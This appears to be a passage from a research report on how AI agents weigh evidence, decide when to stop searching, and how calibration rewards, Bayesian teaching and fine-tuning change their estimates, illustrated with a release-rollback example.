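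The remaining explanation is that the agent has a belief and knows the payoffs but doesn't combine them. Sometimes it only lacks room to do the calculation. Zheng's models, for example, had to reply with the single word "stock" or "bond". When Yamin and colleagues let their models reason about the costs first, the three strongest contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions. Fine-tuning on worked calculations brought this below 2%, but only when the costs were described in ways the models had seen in training. When the costs were described in unfamiliar terms, such as insurance or bets, two of the three did worse than with reasoning alone.

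Zhang and colleagues' agents seem to have kept searching because they lacked a working rule for when to give up, and most didn't follow one when the prompt supplied it. Lack of room to reason can't explain the endless searching, because the agents wrote down a thought before every action. In one condition, they could also see the running count of useless results. For agents that search or investigate over many steps, the lack of a working stopping rule is the best-supported explanation.

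A tester can separate the three causes with the release alert. The agent first states its probability in a copy of the context, then chooses an action in the original, which doesn't mention the harm a needless rollback or a missed fault would do. The tester repeats the choice with that harm stated, and then again with the agent's probability added. If stating the harm removes the errors, the consequences were unclear. If the errors disappear only when the agent is also given its probability, it had probably been acting on a different belief, or on none. If the errors remain, the agent isn't combining the probability with the harm, and the tester should check whether more room to reason helps.

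Software could also make the comparison, rolling back whenever the agent states a probability above 9%. That works only if that probability reflects everything the agent has worked out, which it didn't in the medical tests. Before handing the decision to software, a team should replay past incidents and compare the harm from the agent's own actions with the harm from applying the threshold to its stated probabilities.

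## How training changes the weight given to evidence

Training can change an agent's habits, whereas software that enforces a stopping rule only works around them. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or a person gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Either method can make a model weigh evidence better or worse, depending on what the examples contain or what the reward measures.

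### What the reward counts

Suppose an agent states a probability *q* that a release is faulty after each report, and the correct probability given the reports so far is *b*. If its reward at each step is the Brier score with a minus sign, the expected reward is

−*b*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *b*)*q*²

= −*b*(1 − *b*) − (*q* − *b*)²

Only the last term depends on the agent's answer, and it is highest when *q* equals *b*, so the agent does best by reporting the true probability at every step. The trainer only needs to know whether the release turned out to be faulty, not the true probability.

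Developers often reward only a correct final diagnosis, so the probabilities an agent states along the way don't affect its reward. If one agent says 90% after the first alert and another says 30%, and the correct probability is 30%, both get the same reward as long as they end with the same diagnosis. Under the Brier reward, the first agent would score 0.36 lower on average than the second at that step. A final-answer reward does discourage overconfidence that leads to a wrong diagnosis, but not overconfidence that later evidence corrects. In a real incident, the agent might have shipped a fix before that evidence arrived.

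Developers may also subtract from the reward for each step, to save time or computing. Suppose the diagnosis "sound" is right 70% of the time after one alert, and checking one more independent monitor would raise that to 87%. If each check takes 0.2 off a reward of 1, the agent earns 0.70 on average by answering at once and 0.67 by checking first, so it learns to commit after a single alert. That is right if the delay does enough harm to justify the 0.2 penalty, but if the developer chose 0.2 to cut the computing bill, the agent learns to commit too early.

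A reward for correct diagnoses also gives a missed fault and a false alarm the same penalty, which sets the threshold for rolling back at a 50% chance of a fault. An agent trained this way would not roll back the release at a 30% chance, even where rollbacks do little harm and the right threshold is 9%.

The Brier reward can also teach the wrong behavior. The reward for each step is at most zero and negative on average, so an agent that can end the run at any time scores best by ending it immediately. The trainer can prevent this by scoring a fixed number of steps and reusing the agent's last estimate for any it skipped. The training cases also need to include false alarms in their true proportion. If half the alerts in training are real, the agent scores best by answering 50% after an alert, which is a reaction coefficient of 1.4 in practice.

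### Rewards for calibrated answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two kinds of reward. The model gives an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is right, and earns

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

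Some other scoring rules that reward honesty can favor a deliberately wrong answer over one that might be right. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each of which needed facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

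| | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Reward for correctness and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward had an error rate, calibration error and Brier score of 0.37 each, as happens when a model claims to be certain of every answer. Its calibration error fell during training only because it got more questions right.

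The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error, but the Brier score is less impressive, since stating 62% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.235. The model learned its overall accuracy better than it learned which answers to doubt.

The reward also applies only to the confidence stated with the final answer, so an agent could overreact to every early report and still earn the full reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a reward that also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, which is closer to scoring each step. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) warns that rewarding only correctness can leave a model with most of its probability on a single answer. An incident agent trained that way might stop considering other causes.

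### Imitating a Bayesian model

A trainer can also show a model examples of good updating. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a flight-booking task. A simulated user has fixed preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly to all 624 possible sets of preferences picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

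The researchers fine-tuned three models in two ways. In one set of examples, the recommended flight was always the one the user went on to choose. In the other set, the recommendations came from the Bayesian program and included its many wrong guesses in early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds. Choosing at random would score 33%.

| Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
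|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

The original models learned almost nothing from four more rounds of evidence. Copying Bayesian guesses works better than copying right answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. The guesses depend only on the evidence so far, so a model can probably learn more from each one. In the first rounds, the right answer depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, so it looks partly random. With enough examples, a model should still learn the same probabilities from right answers, because matching their true frequencies is the best way to predict them.

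Some choices are more informative than others. If two flights differ only in price, the user's choice between them is strong evidence of how much they care about price. The original Gemma didn't respond to how informative a choice was, while the version trained on Bayesian guesses responded more than the one trained on correct answers. This is the most direct sign here that training improved the weight given to evidence. The accuracy figures can't show whether beliefs moved by the right amount, because the examples contained recommendations without probabilities.

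### Beliefs that a model uses

A model could imitate the Bayesian program without holding anything like its beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked inside the same models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (2026). The Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the exact program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. Shuffling the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either model.

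The researchers trained simple classifiers to read each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. Both trained models had such beliefs, but the Bayesian model's were more accurate. The researchers then inserted a different belief, such as a strong preference for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. With these two kinds of case weighted equally, the Bayesian model responded correctly 77% of the time and the answer-trained model 52%, close to chance.

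In another test, a program calculated the best recommendation from the beliefs read from each model. Agreement with the exact program rose by 2 percentage points for the Bayesian model, to 86%, and by 9 for the answer-trained model, to 78%. The answer-trained model therefore had useful information that it didn't use in its choices, much like the agents that judged a search tool useless and kept using it. The Bayesian model's remaining errors came mostly from its beliefs.

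The inserted beliefs had an effect only when the researchers changed many positions and several layers of the network at once. This method is coarse, so the percentages are rough estimates of how much each model uses the information it has encoded.

### Writing the belief down in training

Those models received evidence without having to look for it. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to ask questions as well. Its teacher was a small Bayesian program that updated an approximate belief after each answer, then asked the question with the highest expected information gain (the largest expected reduction in uncertainty). The tasks were decoding hidden logic circuits, recommending films and guessing a secret word.

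One group of students learned to copy only the teacher's questions and decisions, while the other also learned to write out the teacher's belief before each action.

| Task | Original model | Copies actions | Also writes beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits fully decoded | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| User's best film found | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Guesses needed for the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

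Writing the belief made little difference for circuits, where the answers to the questions provide most of the solution. It mattered a lot for films, where the model must combine ten comparisons into an estimate of what the user likes. The film student that copied only actions gathered useful evidence but couldn't use it. Giving it the teacher's questions hardly helped, but much of the lost performance was recovered when a Bayesian program drew the conclusion from the student's own questions.

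A written belief can also preserve a mistake. In about 2% of the word games, the student wrongly ruled out the secret word, then kept guessing the same wrong word until the game ended. The teacher never made that error, so the training examples never showed how to recover from it. A trainer could include runs that start from a wrong belief to show the student how later evidence should overturn it.

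A better teacher didn't always produce a better student. On circuits, students that copied the actions of an exact Bayesian program solved 64%, while those that copied the approximate one solved 92%. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because the exact program's choices between equally good questions were harder to predict. They trained each student only once, so chance could also have contributed to the difference.

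### Correcting forecasts that overreact

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tried to correct overreaction directly. They used the kind of forecasting task in which GPT-4o and other models had put too much weight on the latest value. Qwen3-32B saw 40 past values of a series and forecast the next two, round after round. The researchers then regressed its forecast errors on its revisions:

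outcome − forecast = *a* + *b* × (forecast − earlier forecast of the same value)

A correct forecaster has a *b* of zero. When the latest value contained no information about the next one, Qwen's *b* was −0.456, which means that after it raised a forecast by 10, the outcome fell 4.6 below the new forecast on average. When the latest value was the best available forecast, *b* was −0.260. Telling the model to be a sophisticated rational investor changed *b* almost not at all. A warning that explained the bias moved *b* only to −0.438 in the first case and −0.150 in the second.

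The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on about 30,000 rounds, using the mathematically correct forecasts as example answers. On new series, *b* ranged from −0.073 to −0.003 and never differed significantly from zero.

Part of the original coefficient may reflect erratic forecasts rather than attention to the latest value. For the series with no persistence, random forecasts with the same spread as Qwen's would have given a *b* of about −0.44. Training also improved the forecasts less than the coefficients suggest. The correct forecast for that series is always zero, and training cut the spread of the next-step forecasts from 18.9 to 4.0. But the forecasts two steps ahead still had a spread of 12.1, and their average moved further from zero, from 3.0 to 6.0. The regression doesn't show this because, once the next-step forecast is close to zero, its error is almost pure chance and so unrelated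 to the revision, however bad the earlier forecast was.

The researchers also trained Qwen to forecast monthly stock returns. Nobody knows the correct forecast for a stock, so the example answers were the returns that followed, from 2001 to 2011. In tests on data from 2016 to 2024, for each point of a stock's return in the latest month, Qwen raised its forecast by 0.39 points before this training and lowered it by 0.12 points afterward.

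This looks more like an overcorrection than the correction Gao and colleagues describe. In the same period, actual returns fell by only 0.05 points for each point of the previous month's return, and even that figure is uncertain. The average forecast also rose from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%. One possible cause is that the model always gave its most probable answer, which can differ from the average outcome even when a model has learned the whole range of outcomes.

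They also suspect, but didn't test, that preference training, which rewards answers that people like, strengthens this bias because the raters extrapolate too. If raters prefer a confident diagnosis to a hesitant one, the reward rises with stated confidence whatever the evidence. Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. Preference training needn't have this effect, because the result depends on which answers are rewarded. Qiu and colleagues got similar results from Bayesian teaching when they trained on preferences between answers instead of on examples to copy.

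### Learning when to stop looking

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to recognise when they have enough information. The training objective multiplies the reward by a fixed factor for each further step. In the release example, answering after the first alert would be best if that factor were below about 0.81.

The training examples came in pairs. In the medical version, the researchers found conversations in which one question and its answer sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis, and labelled that point "stop". They then replaced that question with a less useful one, so that the chance fell below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue". The two conversations are the same length and differ only in the last question and answer, so a model can't learn when to stop by counting questions.

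Ordinary fine-tuning, without these pairs, produced that shortcut. In the conversations the researchers examined, the model became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. With the pairs, the probability of stopping rose sharply when the patient gave the useful answer. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the pairs also led to more correct diagnoses than asking a fixed number of questions, while the ordinary version barely improved on that approach.

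The researchers also added written explanations to the examples, with less clear benefit. On 102 test conversations, the model trained on pairs alone made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the model also trained on explanations and 57% for the original model. The explanations did make the model's behaviour steadier over a conversation. "Enough" information also meant enough for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that made the diagnoses. A stronger diagnostic model might need fewer questions, so the agent would have to learn new stopping points.

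### What reinforcement learning does to search agents

Reinforcement learning without such pairs also changes when agents stop. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with four search agents trained by reinforcement learning, using 28,493 runs on factual questions. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the evidence at each step was clear and sufficient.

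| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but didn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Original model with worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

The trained agents answered too early less often but held back too long more often. One would expect this from a reward for correct answers with little penalty for searching, and it doesn't show that the agents judge evidence better. An agent that searches well finds good evidence more often, which makes answering too early less common and creates more chances to hold back too long. The trained agents were also less likely to answer at every level of evidence, including when the evidence was good, so at least part of the change was a general reluctance to answer. The overall error in matching answering to the evidence fell only slightly, from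 0.329 to 0.309.

The training also did not make the agents' reasoning more faithful to what they had found. The original model with worked examples based its reasoning on retrieved evidence more often than any of the trained agents, but still in only about 27% of its reasoning steps.

### Training beliefs and decisions separately

A reward for good decisions may leave beliefs untouched, and the reverse. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured both by splitting the harm from a decision into two parts:

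total loss = loss from acting on the stated belief + loss from departing from it

The first part is the expected loss of the action that the stated belief implies, minus that of the best action. The second is the expected loss of the action the agent took, minus that of the action its belief implies. Suppose a needless rollback does little harm, and an agent gives a probability of 5% after the release alert, when the correct answer is 30%, but rolls back anyway. Its stated belief implies leaving the release alone, which has an expected loss 2.26 higher than rolling back, the best action. The first part is therefore 2.26, the second is -2.26, and the total is zero.

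The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tables of invented cases, weather reports that might call for a hail warning, and clinical notes about possible chest infections. In each task they knew the correct probability. Rewarding accurate beliefs improved beliefs but helped decisions much less when the model made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved them but hardly changed beliefs, so the model had probably learned to choose actions directly from the evidence. This is consistent with Aggarwal's finding that a small model learned to decline unanswerable questions while its stated probabilities became unreliable.

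Using one kind of reward for half of the examples and the other kind for the rest improved both, whether or not the model could see its stated belief when it chose. A fourth scheme had the model state a belief and then rewarded actions that followed from it. This worked very well in conversations with the same two steps, but less well when the model could not see the belief. An incident agent trained this way should be able to see its latest estimate when it decides.

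### What carried over to new tasks

A team can't train an agent on every kind of outage, so it matters whether better weighing of evidence carries over.

| Training | Tested on something new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and calibration reward (Damani and colleagues) | Six other sets of questions | Calibration error 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training |
| Bayesian guesses (Qiu and colleagues) | Hotels, web shopping, human users | Clear gains for hotels and shopping, mixed for human users |
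| Questions and written beliefs (Li and colleagues) | The one task of the three left out of training | No gain, and one case of harm |
| Correct forecasts (Gao and colleagues) | Only new data of the same kind | Transfer between series and stocks not tested |
| Paired conversations (Liu and colleagues) | Skin conditions | A smaller gain |
| Belief and decision rewards (Sun and colleagues) | New error costs, an option to defer | Gains carried over, except to formats unlike the training |

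The search agents have no row because they were tested on the kind of factual question they had trained on. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested only the flight task, so nobody knows whether the beliefs they found guide choices about hotels. A second study of calibration rewards, *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), had less encouraging results. A Brier reward cut calibration error on trivia questions from 42 to 16 points but left it at about 33 on school mathematics. The trained model did get better at giving its right mathematical answers more confidence than its wrong ones, but its confidence still didn't match how often it was right.

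Bayesian teaching carried over to new tasks and training on written beliefs did not, but the two were tested on different kinds of task. In both the flight and hotel tasks, the model infers fixed preferences from a series of choices. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on shopping, which used real products and longer descriptions. Decoding a circuit and recommending a film need different calculations, and practice at one didn't help with the other. The models seem to have learned a method for one type of inference that works with new subject matter, rather than a general skill of weighing evidence.

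A single accuracy figure can mislead, because a model with good base rates can score well without learning from evidence. In the test with 500 human users, the original models did well after one round because they already predicted that users would prefer cheap flights, as most people do. They didn't improve with more evidence, but the models trained on Bayesian guesses did.

### Will better models make this unnecessary?

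Training models to weigh evidence may be unnecessary, because larger models with reasoning and tools will do it anyway. There is good evidence for part of this claim. Sun and colleagues gave leading models tables of past cases and asked for the probability of a new outcome, along with decisions under nine different error penalties. With at most one feature to consider, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning and two Gemini models made no errors. When given the probability, GPT-5.5 with reasoning also reliably chose the right action. Filbry and colleagues likewise found near-exact updating once models could reason.

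The models again made errors in belief when the cases had three or five features. Some of these may have been reasonable disagreements, because the prompt didn't say that the outcome depended only on how many features were present. The errors shrank when the researchers scored the models against a rule that treated each feature separately. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often chose badly even in the simplest cases, which matters for an agent with two seconds to answer.

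The case for targeted training is that a larger model rewarded only for correct final answers still loses nothing by being overconfident early and correcting itself later. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both overreacted to published biology results, so the problem had not disappeared in strong models by 2026. But nearly all the training experiments used models with under 10 billion parameters, and the largest model had 32 billion. The experiments show that developers can reduce these errors in small models, but not that leading models need the same training or that it would work on them.

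Reasoning and tools have worked better than training for calculation, so training a leading model to apply Bayes' rule to stated numbers would probably be wasted effort. Targeted training makes more sense for judging how diagnostic messy evidence is and for knowing when to stop, where ordinary rewards give weaker guidance. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a leading model on the same incident logs, including false alarms. They would reward one copy for the correct final diagnosis and the other for its Brier score after every report. They would then give both copies logs from unfamiliar systems, with short and long limits on reasoning. If the second copy's early estimates are no better when both have time to reason, the extra training isn't needed. If its estimates are still better, more reasoning alone won't fix the problem.
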